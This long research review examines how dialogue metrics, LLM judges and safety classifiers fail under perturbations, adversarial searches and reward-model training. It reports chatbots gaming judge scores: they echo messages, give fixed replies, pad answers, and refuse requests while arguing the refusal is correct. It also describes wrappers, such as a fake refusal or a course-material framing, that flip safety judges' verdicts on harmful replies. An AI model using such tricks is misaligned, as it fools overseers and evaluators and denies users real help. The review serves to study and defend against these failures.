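The three tags are "teacher:", "agent:" and "user:". Static phrases, such as "Hello" and the unfinished "I will do", replace the reference. To break the grammar, the script removes the punctuation or the stopwords (common words such as "the"), keeps only nouns and verbs or only nouns, shuffles or reverses the words, or repeats words at random with a probability of 0.2. For repeated context, it replaces the reference with the previous message or puts that message before the reference. In Topical-Chat, it can also replace the reference with one of the supplied facts.

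This produces 1,900 altered replies for DailyDialog and 1,200 for Topical-Chat. The evaluator scores the original and altered replies separately, and a tie counts as a failure. The paper's text defines the success rate as the share of cases in which the original scores higher, but its tables report the share in which it does not, so 0 is the best result. The failure rates given here come from the tables.

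Vasselli and colleagues tested UniEval and their own LLM judge, PromptEval, which they ran on four language models. The model they call GPT-4 is GPT-4o from May 2024. For DailyDialog, PromptEval rates content, grammar, relevance and overall quality from 1 to 5 and averages the four ratings. The researchers dropped DialogRPT before the robustness tests because its correlation with human ratings on DailyDialog was only 0.016.

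### Correlation beside failure rate

In the table, correlation means Kendall's tau with human ratings of overall quality. "Direct" means the judge's rating is a whole number, and "weighted" means it accounts for the probabilities the model assigned to each possible rating.

| Evaluator | DailyDialog: correlation | DailyDialog: failure rate | Topical-Chat: correlation | Topical-Chat: failure rate |
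| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniEval | 0.349 | 23% | 0.487 | 1% |
| Llama 2, direct | 0.418 | 23% | 0.445 | 10% |
| Llama 2, weighted | 0.393 | 15% | 0.460 | 9% |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.514 | 23% | 0.440 | 6% |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.488 | 17% | 0.452 | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.508 | 17% | 0.473 | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.488 | 12% | 0.474 | 3% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.562 | 10% | 0.616 | 1% |
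| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 3% | 0.590 | 1% |

GPT-4o has both the highest correlation with human judgments and the best robustness, so correlation is of some use as a guide to robustness. It is a much weaker guide among the other evaluators. On DailyDialog, Mixtral with direct scoring correlates far better with human judgments than UniEval does, yet both fail 23 percent of the time. On Topical-Chat, UniEval and GPT-3.5 with direct scoring have similar correlations, but UniEval fails 1 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 fails 14 percent. Later research found that agreement with people is also a poor guide to the robustness of safety judges.

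The researchers gave each family equal weight when they averaged the failure rates, so the two kinds of repeated context in DailyDialog count as much as the seven static phrases. If every altered reply counted equally, UniEval's failure rate on DailyDialog would be about 12 percent instead of 23, and GPT-4o's rate with direct scoring would be 7.5 percent instead of 10. Nobody knows how often a real chatbot would produce each kind of reply, so neither average is right in general, and the rates for single families are more informative.

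Developers still promote new evaluators by citing their correlations with human ratings. *MILE-RefHumEval* (2026), for example, reports higher correlations on Topical-Chat for its own evaluator than for G-Eval, an earlier LLM judge. Topical-Chat is a poor place to look for weaknesses, because nearly every evaluator that Vasselli and colleagues tested failed less often there than on DailyDialog.

### Ties and weighted scores

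To produce a direct score, the judge outputs a whole number, normally the one to which it assigns the highest probability. The weighted score uses all five probabilities:

S = Σ P(v) · v, for v from 1 to 5,

where P(v) is the probability that the model outputs the rating v. Suppose a judge rates the soda reply and the same reply with "agent:" in front, and assigns these invented probabilities:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Direct score | Weighted score |
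| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original reply | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Reply with tag | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 |

For the original, the weighted score is 0.05 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 4.30. The most likely rating is 4 in both cases, so the judge fails under direct scoring because the replies tie. It passes under weighted scoring because the scores differ by half a point. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that the weighted average keeps more information about a judge's uncertainty than its most likely score does.

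Averaging four whole-number ratings, as PromptEval does, removes some ties, but the averages are still equal if the tag changes none of the four ratings. On DailyDialog, GPT-4o failed on 27 percent of the speaker tags with direct scoring and 3 percent with weighted scoring. Vasselli and colleagues attribute the higher figure to frequent ties. The 3 percent is good evidence that the tags affected GPT-4o's probabilities. If they hadn't, small random variations would have put the tagged reply ahead about half the time.

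The judge passes if it penalises the tag at all, even with a score of 4.29 instead of 4.30. A difference that small determines which of two replies ranks higher, but it hardly matters to a developer who reports an average score.

GPT-4o's correlation on DailyDialog was slightly higher with direct scoring than with weighted scoring (0.562 against 0.526), and the other three models showed the same pattern. The way the statistic handles ties may partly explain this. Software often computes a version called tau-b, which divides by √(pairs that people ordered × pairs that the judge ordered) instead of by the total number of pairs. Suppose people order 100 pairs of replies. With direct scoring, the judge agrees on 60, disagrees on 15 and gives ties on 25, so tau-b is 45/√(100 × 75), or 0.52. With weighted scoring, it has to order those 25 pairs too. If it gets 13 right and 12 wrong, tau-b falls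 to (73 − 27)/100, or 0.46, although the judge has only replaced ties with guesses. Dividing by the total number of pairs would instead give 0.45 for direct scoring and 0.46 for weighted. The paper does not specify which version of the statistic it reports.

Direct scoring is not always better than weighted scoring. Vasselli and colleagues write that direct scoring consistently correlates slightly better on both data sets, but in their table, weighted scoring does slightly better for three of the four models on Topical-Chat. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two methods in 120 combinations of judges and settings, and the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92.

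Weighted scoring is therefore the better default for ranking similar replies. It requires the model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Zhang and colleagues could not get them for ChatGPT and PaLM 2, so they asked for each rating five times and averaged the answers. Averaging can also break ties if the ratings vary between runs, but it costs five times as much.

### Should a tag or a missing full stop lower the score?

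Vasselli and colleagues also report a failure rate for each alteration when models score DailyDialog replies directly. With 100 conversations, each percentage point is one reply. GPT-4o failed on 143 of the 1,900 altered replies, including 82 with speaker tags and 19 with missing punctuation. It failed on 42 of the remaining 1,500, or 2.8 percent. Whether GPT-4o has a serious problem therefore depends mostly on whether speaker tags and missing punctuation should affect the score.

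People barely lower their ratings when a reply loses its punctuation. In the ADEM tests, Sai and colleagues had people rate samples of 150 altered replies, and those without punctuation averaged 4.83 out of 5. The average was 4.6 with the 25 most common stopwords removed and 4.2 with a longer list removed. It fell much further, to 2.78, when the script kept only nouns, pronouns and verbs. These replies came from Twitter, where people may be especially tolerant, but DailyDialog replies are short too, and removing the full stop after "soda" does no harm to the conversation. A judge that gives both versions the same whole-number score is probably scoring them as most people would.

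The case against speaker tags is stronger, because a chatbot that starts its messages with "user:" has a fault that its developer would want to know about. But the judge may not treat the tag as part of the message. In PromptEval's prompt, the speakers are called Alice and Bob, and the sample reply already starts with a name: "Bob: Cash, credit card, or debit card?" After a label like that, "agent:" could easily look like leftover formatting. The results for different tags fit this explanation. GPT-4o failed on 42 percent of the "agent:" tags and 39 percent of the "user:" tags but only 1 percent of the "teacher:" tags, probably because "agent" and "user" are common labels in chat transcripts and "teacher" is not.

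It is always an error for a tag to raise a reply's score. Vasselli and colleagues found that some judges, including Llama 2 with weighted scoring and GPT-3.5 with direct scoring, gave tagged replies higher ratings for content, as DialogRPT had done in the contest. The failure rate combines these errors with harmless ties, so reporting wins, ties and losses separately would be more useful.

The treatment of tags also affects one of the paper's clearest comparisons, between GPT-4o and a January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the version that rated VirCo's replies. Their correlations with human ratings were almost the same (0.562 and 0.560), but the preview failed on 283 altered replies, almost twice as many as GPT-4o. Of those 283 failures, 192 involved tags and 36 involved punctuation. On everything else, the preview failed 55 times and GPT-4o 42 times, a small difference, so the comparison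 is only limited evidence that correlation hides differences in robustness. Most of GPT-4o's improvement from weighted scoring also comes from tags.

Some static phrases are also doubtful as tests. "I don't know, what do you think?" is a good answer to "What did you want to drink?", so scoring it as high as the soda reply is not an obvious mistake. Another GPT-4 Turbo preview, from November 2023, failed on this phrase in 30 percent of conversations. Without human ratings of the altered replies, nobody can tell how many of those failures were real.

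A developer who cares about tags or repetition can put a rule in the judge's prompt. The GPT-4o judge in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) is instructed to lower the scores of replies that repeat themselves or contain filler. But judges don't always follow such rules. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions, and reversed the criterion that the judge had to apply. The judge's verdict should have reversed as well, but it stayed the same for 83.2 percent of the replies from one chatbot and 67.8 percent of those from another. A reversed medical criterion may reward bad advice, which could partly explain the result. A rule about speaker tags doesn't have this problem and should be easier to follow, but a developer would still need to test it.

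Judges can also follow the prompt too readily. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) told Google's Gemini 1 that a human expert had rated a dialogue reply very low when the real ratings were high, or very high when they were low. Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality, calculated across Gemini and three human raters, fell from 0.17 to −0.68.

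### Echoes of the conversation

Repeated context gives firmer evidence than tags, because almost anyone would agree that "What did you want to drink?" is a bad reply to "What did you want to drink?" On DailyDialog, UniEval failed on 76 percent of the repeated-context replies. This figure averages two alterations, one that only repeats the context and one that repeats it and then gives the real answer. Even if UniEval failed on every reply of the second kind, it must have failed on about half of the first. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning to score well on such a metric could learn to repeat what its users say.

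GPT-3.5 with direct scoring failed on 41 percent of the bare echoes and 55 percent of the echoes followed by an answer. GPT-4o failed on 1 percent of the first kind and 11 percent of the second. Both models used the same prompt, which reserves the top relevance rating for replies without "needless repetition", so the difference must come from the models.

On Topical-Chat, UniEval's failure rate for repeated context was only 4 percent. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that longer conversations and replies make it easier to distinguish a real answer from repeated context. With direct scoring, Mixtral's failure rate fell from 43 to 9 percent, which supports this explanation. But GPT-3.5's fell only from 48 to 40 percent, so length can't be the whole explanation.

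UniEval also had an advantage on Topical-Chat because its developers trained it on artificial examples made from that dataset. Vasselli and colleagues checked that none of their 60 conversations were in the training data, but the style and subjects would still have been similar. For DailyDialog, they had to rewrite some of UniEval's questions because that dataset supplied no facts to refer to. The drop from 76 to 4 percent therefore probably reflects differences in both reply length and similarity to the training data. A developer who tested UniEval only on Topical-Chat would have wrongly concluded that it could also recognise echoes in other datasets.

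### Altered answers in a 2025 evaluation contest

ELOQUENT is a series of contests in which research teams submit language-model systems for testing. In one 2025 task, evaluators had to score answers to questions about a given text, from 0 to 100. This is closer to marking an exam than to judging a conversation, but the alterations are similar. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, shuffled the words of some answers and, for others, replaced the text with one of a different kind. The average scores were:

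| Evaluator | Unaltered | Shuffled answer or wrong text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 65.5 | 13.3 |

Šindelář and Bojar expected scores near 0 after the alteration, but Mistral's average score hardly changed. Its standard deviation on the unaltered answers was almost 48, close to the maximum possible with that average, so it must have given nearly every answer either 0 or 100. A judge that uses only the two ends of the scale will give many ties and can't register slight damage to an answer. The organisers noticed this pattern in other systems too, and for their own evaluator, GPT-4.1 nano, they used a scale from 0 to 5 with a description of each level.

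Zero is probably too strict a target. Some answers, such as "TRUE, SECTION C", are still understandable after shuffling. An answer can also be true even if the text doesn't support it. One question was how bacteria produce human insulin, but the text was about a Czech political party. Gemma gave 95 to an answer that explained insulin production and 100 to one that pointed out that the text did not contain the information. Only the second followed the rules of the task, so the 95 is an error, but it is less alarming than a high score for scrambled words.

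Of two other tests, one used mismatched or nonsensical questions and the other used answers to different questions about the same material. The paper's text and captions disagree about which results belong to which test, but every evaluator gave higher scores in both than to the shuffled answers and wrong texts. Gemma's averages in the two tests were 59 and 67. These evaluators therefore detected answers to different questions less reliably than shuffled answers or wrong texts.

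Šindelář and Bojar suggest using disagreement between evaluators as a warning sign. Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano put 82 percent of the contestants' unaltered answers in the same third of the scale, but only 56 percent of the answers with shuffled words. When the question's words were out of order, however, they agreed 85 percent of the time, so the method would catch some corrupted items and miss others.

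### Tests from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Vasselli benchmark on the leading models of 2026. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) has the closest design. It also uses a script to damage good replies, but it shows the judge both versions and asks which is better. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. In English, it chose the original in 81.5 percent of the comparisons in which it picked a winner, but it gave the same verdict for only 63 percent of the pairs when the order of the two replies was swapped.

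The judge preferred replies padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5 percent) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25 percent). All 40 comparisons in each language came from just ten original replies. That is too little data to show that the judge is worse in Hindi, and the results can't be extended to larger models.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested stronger judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not on ordinary conversation. Some of their tests used changes that should not affect the score, either rewording a text without changing its meaning or changing only its layout with blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. On two of the three data sets with both kinds of change, student essays and replies to harmful requests, the judges did worst on layout changes. They did better on rewording, although Gemini 2.5 Pro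 gave the expected score to only 40 percent of the reworded essays.

Each test had only about ten samples, and on the essays a judge had to give exactly the expected score on a six-point scale, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the failures. Still, Dev and colleagues count a judge as unreliable if blank lines change its score, while Vasselli and colleagues count it as unreliable if a missing full stop leaves its score unchanged. A judge that ignored formatting completely would pass the first test and fail the second. Developers therefore have to decide whether they want scores to reflect formatting before they can use either result to choose a judge.

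## Searching automatically for replies that an evaluator overrates

A scripted test can only find faults that somebody thought of in advance. In an automated search, a program writes replies, the evaluator scores them, and the program uses the scores to write replies that score higher. If the search ends with high-scoring replies that are plainly bad, the researchers have found a weakness without having to guess it first.

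### Rewarding a chatbot for its score

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, ran such a search with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The chatbot Blenderbot replied to a conversation, a trained metric scored the reply, and the score served as the reward. The researchers repeated each 7,500-update search ten times and kept the run with the highest score.

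They tested six scores from four metrics, all from before LLM judges became common. USR provides a relevance score, a fluency score, and a combined score. MAUDE was trained by contrasting real replies with false ones. BlenderLM is the score Blenderbot's language model gives a reply, and ATT estimates whether a person wrote the reply.

There were 18 searches across three data sets. By the researchers' classification, the chatbot ended up giving the same reply to every conversation in 13 searches, copying the conversation in three, and filling a template with words from the conversation in two. In one DailyDialog example, a speaker said he had discussed a matter with his superior the day before. The chatbot trained on MAUDE answered, "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE scored this reply 0.99 out of 1.

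The table gives average scores for PersonaChat, in which strangers get to know each other. On the other two data sets, the published scores for human replies match those of one chatbot on five of the six measures, which looks like a copying error.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Human replies | Replies found by the search | Copied conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USR, relevance | 0.605 | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.925 |
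| USR, fluency | 0.303 | 0.267 | 0.852 | 0.794 |
| USR, combined | 0.585 | 7.512 | 7.542 | 8.933 |
| ATT | −0.099 | 0.002 | 0.813 | 0.0001 |
| MAUDE | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.898 |
| BlenderLM | 0.266 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.223 |

USR's relevance score correlated best with human ratings, yet it was higher for a fixed reply about loving music than for the replies people had written, even in a conversation about tea with honey.

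Deriu and colleagues suggest that USR's combined score is somewhat more resistant to the templates that the search found on the other two data sets. Those templates scored below the published figures for human replies, although those figures may be wrong. But on all three data sets, copying the conversation scored much higher than the replies that the search found, so the search missed a better trick that takes a single line of code. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is sound, and scripted tests are still worth running alongside it.

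Nobody collected human ratings of the replies that the search found. Crowdworkers rated 2,000 ordinary replies from people and chatbots on a scale from 0 to 2, and the human-written ones averaged between 1.6 and 1.8, but the table gives no ratings for the fixed and copied replies. The claim that these are bad therefore rests on reading them. Reading is enough to judge the reply that ATT rated highest on PersonaChat, a string of swear words and exclamation marks. The claim is less convincing for the reply that BlenderLM rated highest on Empathetic Dialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional experiences: "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" Many users with bad news would find that a decent answer.

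The chatbot's fault in that case is giving everyone the same answer, which a metric that scores one reply at a time cannot detect. A developer can find it by counting identical replies, as Deriu and colleagues did when they sorted the results.

### Turning the search into a defence

ATT's poor result is surprising because its developers had trained it against this kind of search. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, trained a generator, which writes replies, against a discriminator, which distinguishes them from human ones. In the attack phase, reinforcement learning trains the generator to write replies that the discriminator scores more highly. In the defence phase, the discriminator trains on the replies it misclassified as human. After about 30 rounds, its accuracy stayed above 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for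 guessing.

Gao and colleagues trained the discriminator on replies from all earlier rounds, because otherwise it forgot old attacks while learning new ones. They also added a second classifier that checks whether a reply belongs to its conversation. Without this classifier, the generator tended to find one pattern that worked everywhere, much like Blenderbot's fixed replies, and the discriminator learned little from seeing that pattern repeatedly.

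The contest improved accuracy on replies from GPT-3, which the discriminator had never seen. Accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent when GPT-3 chose its most likely words and from 46 to 63 percent when it sampled words at random. Both results are for a 2020 language model, and the task was to recognise human writing rather than good replies.

A year later, Deriu and colleagues' search found near-gibberish that ATT scored at 0.813. Distribution shift partly explains this. Gao and colleagues trained ATT on Reddit, and on PersonaChat it gave human replies an average of 0.002, so it was failing even without an attack. ATT did best on Empathetic Dialogues, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.385, but even there a fixed reply scored 0.731 while human replies averaged 0.120. The contest had protected ATT against the attacks that came up in it, but a different chatbot found attacks that the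 contest had not covered.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had more success with larger evaluators. A reward model is a trained evaluator whose scores serve as the reward in chatbot training. The researchers trained an attacking model to write replies that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models. For example, they gave high scores to replies with random text in the middle. The researchers then added about 1,000 of these bad replies to the training data for a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked, and chatbot training could run three times as long before the scores stopped reflecting quality.

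In their experiments, a large disagreement between two reward models usually indicated a bad reply if the reply came from the attacking model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for those replies, but almost zero (−0.05) for ordinary ones.

Adversarial training can improve a reward model without improving its results in ordinary validation. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the reward model with the strongest adversarial training did worse than the original on held-out data but produced better chatbots.

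### Language models that write the test cases

*Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvEval, a search method that needs no reinforcement learning. A language model writes a reply to a conversation, and two evaluators score it: the one under test and a stronger one that stands in for a person. AdvEval then gives the language model its ten best attempts so far, each with a number showing how far the two scores differ, and prompts it to write a reply that widens the gap. For dialogue, Google's PaLM 2 both wrote the replies and served as the stronger evaluator.

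The method looks for bad replies that the evaluator overrates and good replies that it underrates. On a scale from 0 to 100, a reply counts as overrated if PaLM 2 scores it below 30 and the tested evaluator scores it more than 40 points higher. Chen and colleagues used 100 conversations from each of four data sets. Their evaluators included UniEval and small open-weight LLM judges such as Vicuna-13B.

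AdvEval found an overrated reply in 92.5 percent of cases, averaged over seven evaluators that don't use a reference response. The best scripted alternative, which used a negated version of the previous message as the reply, succeeded in 47.8 percent. In a smaller test on 50 conversations, with a GPT-3.5 model as the evaluator, AdvEval found overrated replies in 84 percent of cases but underrated ones in only 24 percent. All these evaluators are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading evaluators of 2026.

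The 92.5 percent success rate is probably too high even for the models of the time, because it relies on PaLM 2's labels to determine which replies are bad. Three students labelled a sample of AdvEval's dialogue replies as good or not good, and PaLM 2's labels matched their majority in 75 percent of cases. If PaLM 2's labels were wrong equally often for good and bad replies, the true success rate would be nearer 70 percent.

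A search for replies on which two fallible evaluators disagree will also collect the mistakes of both. In one published example, a diner asks whether a dish is good after the other speaker has insisted that he try it. AdvEval generated "I have never had it" as a bad reply. It is odd coming from someone who has just recommended the dish, but it does answer the question, and some people would accept it.

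Retraining did not help much against AdvEval. Chen and colleagues retrained one metric, PoE-Large, on 3,649 of AdvEval's replies, and AdvEval still found overrated replies in 97 to 99 percent of cases. The same treatment nearly eliminated failures from a simpler attack that swaps words for synonyms. Chen and colleagues think AdvEval's replies are too varied for the metric to learn a pattern. They also retrained the metric only once, whereas Bukharin and colleagues searched again after each round of retraining.

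### A bad reply exists, but how common is it?

A successful search proves that a bad reply can get a high score, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would write one, because the search discards everything that scores badly. AdvEval's 92.5 percent is the share of conversations for which the search succeeded, not the share of ordinary scores that are wrong.

Replies that an evaluator overrates can be very rare in ordinary use. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied LLM judges that mark answers to mathematics problems and sometimes accept worthless ones, such as a lone symbol. They searched 174,760 ordinary responses from a small language model for 14 known kinds of worthless answer and found 19 instances, or about one in 9,200 responses. A developer who used such a judge only to measure that model's accuracy could safely ignore these flaws.

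Picking replies by score makes overrated replies more common. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's replies have a flaw that the evaluator overrates, and a developer generates 16 replies to each message and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 16 has the flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. If the evaluator always scores flawed replies highest, users will see the flaw in about 15 percent of replies instead of 1 percent. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a developer compares several versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the best average score.

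Training goes further, because each high score makes similar replies more likely the next time. Lyu and colleagues found that the first flaw a model learns to exploit depends on its exposure:

exposure = how often the model produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it.

In a training step with 256 responses, a flaw that appears in 2 percent of them and gets past the judge 60 percent of the time is rewarded about three times. A flaw that appears in 0.1 percent and gets past the judge 95 percent of the time is rewarded about once every four steps. The model will probably learn the first flaw sooner, although the judge is worse at detecting the second.

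To test this, the researchers first taught the model to produce the flaws at chosen rates, because without this training it exploited none of them within 300 training steps. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it always started with the one that had the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The model exploited flaws only on problems it could rarely solve, where a worthless answer was often the only one to earn a reward. These were mathematics problems, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for conversation, but it explains why a developer needs to test the chatbot as well as the judge.

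### Training chatbots on an LLM judge's scores

Recent experiments show that LLM judges can fail as rewards in much the same way as the older metrics did. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the next message in DailyDialog conversations. A second copy of the model compared each message with what the person had actually said and scored it out of 2 for similar meaning and complete information.

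The average score rose steadily, to about 1.4, or 1.8 if the model reasoned before answering. In a blind test on 100 conversations per model, two people chose between the model's message and the one a human had written. The original model won 36.5 percent of the time, and the models trained on the judge's scores never won. A model trained only to imitate the human messages won 47.25 percent of the time.

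This study includes human ratings, which Deriu and colleagues' study lacks, and it found some of the same ways to inflate scores. The trained models repeated recent messages word for word, wrote at great length and asked needless questions. When the researchers filtered out some of these behaviours and added a reward based on length, others appeared. The evaluator still overrated replies when it was given the real reply for comparison.

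The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use for training. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models had learned to exploit Qwen, and a model trained against Claude might have found different tricks.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a trick a chatbot learns from one judge can also lead stronger judges to overrate its replies. They trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained chatbots on general requests using the small judges' scores. But when the small judges scored replies without reasoning first, their scores for the chatbots rose while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, so a check with the larger model would have revealed the problem.

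With judges that reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b also gave the chatbots high scores, even though its prompt contained a rule against replies designed to win high scores. The researchers read the replies and found that the chatbots had learned to decline the request and then argue that declining was correct. GPT-4.1 also overrated these replies. On a benchmark of creative writing requests, it preferred a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

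The two kinds of judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on ordinary replies, so validation before training revealed little of the difference between them. A second judge is a useful check, but Liu and colleagues' result means that a developer also needs people to read the trained chatbot's replies.

Developers already use such rewards for emotional-support chatbots, whose users may be grieving or in distress. *RLVER* (2025) replaces the usual reward model with a simulated user whose emotional state provides the score, partly to avoid this kind of exploitation. A language model still produces that score, so a chatbot could learn to write replies that score well but would not please a person. *Kardia-R1* (2025) describes a chatbot trained with a judge that follows a written rubric. Its developers scored the chatbot with GPT-5-mini but also had people compare its replies with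 those of the strongest competing system.

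## Changing a reply's style but not its content: tests of safety judges

A harmful reply can look safe if, for example, it opens with an apology or includes a disclaimer. Genuine refusals often contain such phrases, so a safety judge may come to treat the phrases themselves as signs of safety.

Researchers use a paired design to test whether a reply's style affects a safety judge's verdict. The judge sees the same reply with and without a change that has no bearing on safety, such as an added apology. If the verdict changes, one verdict must be wrong, and researchers can tell which from a label for the original reply. Comparing apologetic replies with plain ones would not isolate the effect of the apology, because most apologetic replies really are refusals.

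### Nine wrappers and eight judges

Zhou and colleagues applied this design to 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on chatbots and the resulting replies. The chatbot had complied with a harmful request in half of the replies and refused in the other half. Each reply answers a single message, so the results don't cover longer conversations.

The researchers put six wrappers around the harmful replies to make them sound safe, and three around the refusals to make them sound dangerous. A program checked that the reply inside each wrapper matched the original byte for byte. This preserves the content more reliably than having a language model reword the reply, because rewording may drop or soften some of it.

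Five of the wrappers change only the tone, by adding a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics, a passage of fake reasoning, a moralising ending or, for refusals, a lecture. The other four also add a claim. For example, one puts a refusal before the harmful text, and another presents the text as course material.

Seven of the eight judges use a language model. GPT-4o-mini appears twice, once with a general grading prompt and once with a shorter prompt that tells it to grade only the content. DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 also use the general prompt. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, from OpenAI, are purpose-built classifiers. The eighth is a simple program that looks for refusal phrases. The whole experiment cost less than $10 in model fees.

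The table gives flip rates for the harmful replies, meaning the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe".

| Judge | Noise floor | Highest rate for a tone-only wrapper | Course material | Refusal in front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
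| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most wrappers hardly changed most judges' verdicts. Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 showed large effects, and they did so for different wrappers. Putting a refusal before the harmful text changed 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts but only one of Claude's. Presenting the text as course material changed 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277 correct verdicts but very few of GPT-4o-mini's. When the reply itself was a refusal, no language-model judge had a flip rate above 2.3 percent.

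The flip rate of OpenAI's classifier never exceeded its noise floor with any of the nine wrappers, and was highest on refusals, at 1.2 percent. A judge can therefore resist these wrappers, but a developer can't assume that every purpose-built classifier will, because Llama Guard 4 is also purpose-built and did not.

### Ruling out chance

If a wrapper had no effect, a few verdicts would still change, but about as many would go from "safe" to "unsafe" as the other way. McNemar's test checks whether the difference between the two directions is larger than chance would likely produce. When a refusal was placed before the reply, 58 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe" and 2 went the other way. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a trillion trials. Testing nine wrappers on each judge makes it more likely that at least one will appear to have an effect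 by chance, so the researchers also corrected for the number of tests.

The noise floor overstates how often a verdict would change by chance between two readings, because Zhou and colleagues measured it with three readings and a flip compares only two. If a judge labels a given reply "unsafe" with probability p at each reading, two readings differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and three readings fail to agree with probability 3p(1 − p), which is one and a half times as large. DeepSeek's floor of 4.8 percent therefore corresponds to about 3.2 percent of verdicts changing between two readings. Its highest flip rate was only slightly higher, at 3.5 percent, so its flips are still indistinguishable from noise.

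Repeating the evaluation does not solve the problem. When the researchers scored each wrapped reply three times and took the majority verdict, GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate fell only from 19.9 to 18.2 percent. The refusal did make this judge less consistent, and its three verdicts disagreed on 10 percent of the wrapped replies, compared with 0.5 percent of the originals. Llama Guard 4 made its errors more consistently. With the course-material wrapper, 11.9 percent of the replies flipped in all three readings.

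Some wrappers made judges more accurate, a gain that the flip rate leaves out. Adding a disclaimer led Claude to catch 10 harmful replies that it had missed, without missing any that it had caught before. A moralising ending did the same for 16 replies that Llama Guard 4 had missed. Both wrappers include a warning that the material is dangerous, which a judge could reasonably take as a hint.

### Tone and claims

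Calling the changed verdict an error is fair even for the course material, because the course is fictitious. The objection that a wrapper with a claim changes more than style does have some force here, since a moderation policy might allow such material in a course and forbid it elsewhere.

The objection doesn't apply to the tone-only wrappers, whose effects were much smaller. On average, they flipped 2.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7 percent of Llama Guard 4's, compared with at most 0.6 percent for any other language-model judge. The wrappers that add a claim flipped about three times as many for these two weaker judges, 6.2 and 5.3 percent respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, that difference comes entirely from the refusal, since the other three claims flipped between 0.8 and 1.9 percent of its verdicts, no more than tone alone did.

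The evidence that tone alone affects verdicts is suggestive. Wrapping replies in a reflection on ethics had the largest effect, changing 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and 5 the other way. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, before correcting for the number of tests. A second test compared the 14 changes with repeated judgments of the same replies without the wrapper. Those repeated verdicts were always the same, so the wrapper almost certainly made some difference, but it may have made the verdicts less consistent as much as it shifted them towards "safe".

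### Which replies flipped

The refusal flipped 39 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B and 26 percent on those from Llama-2-7B, but only 8 percent on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all four chatbots habitually refused before complying, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, would make the two open-weight models look safer than they were.

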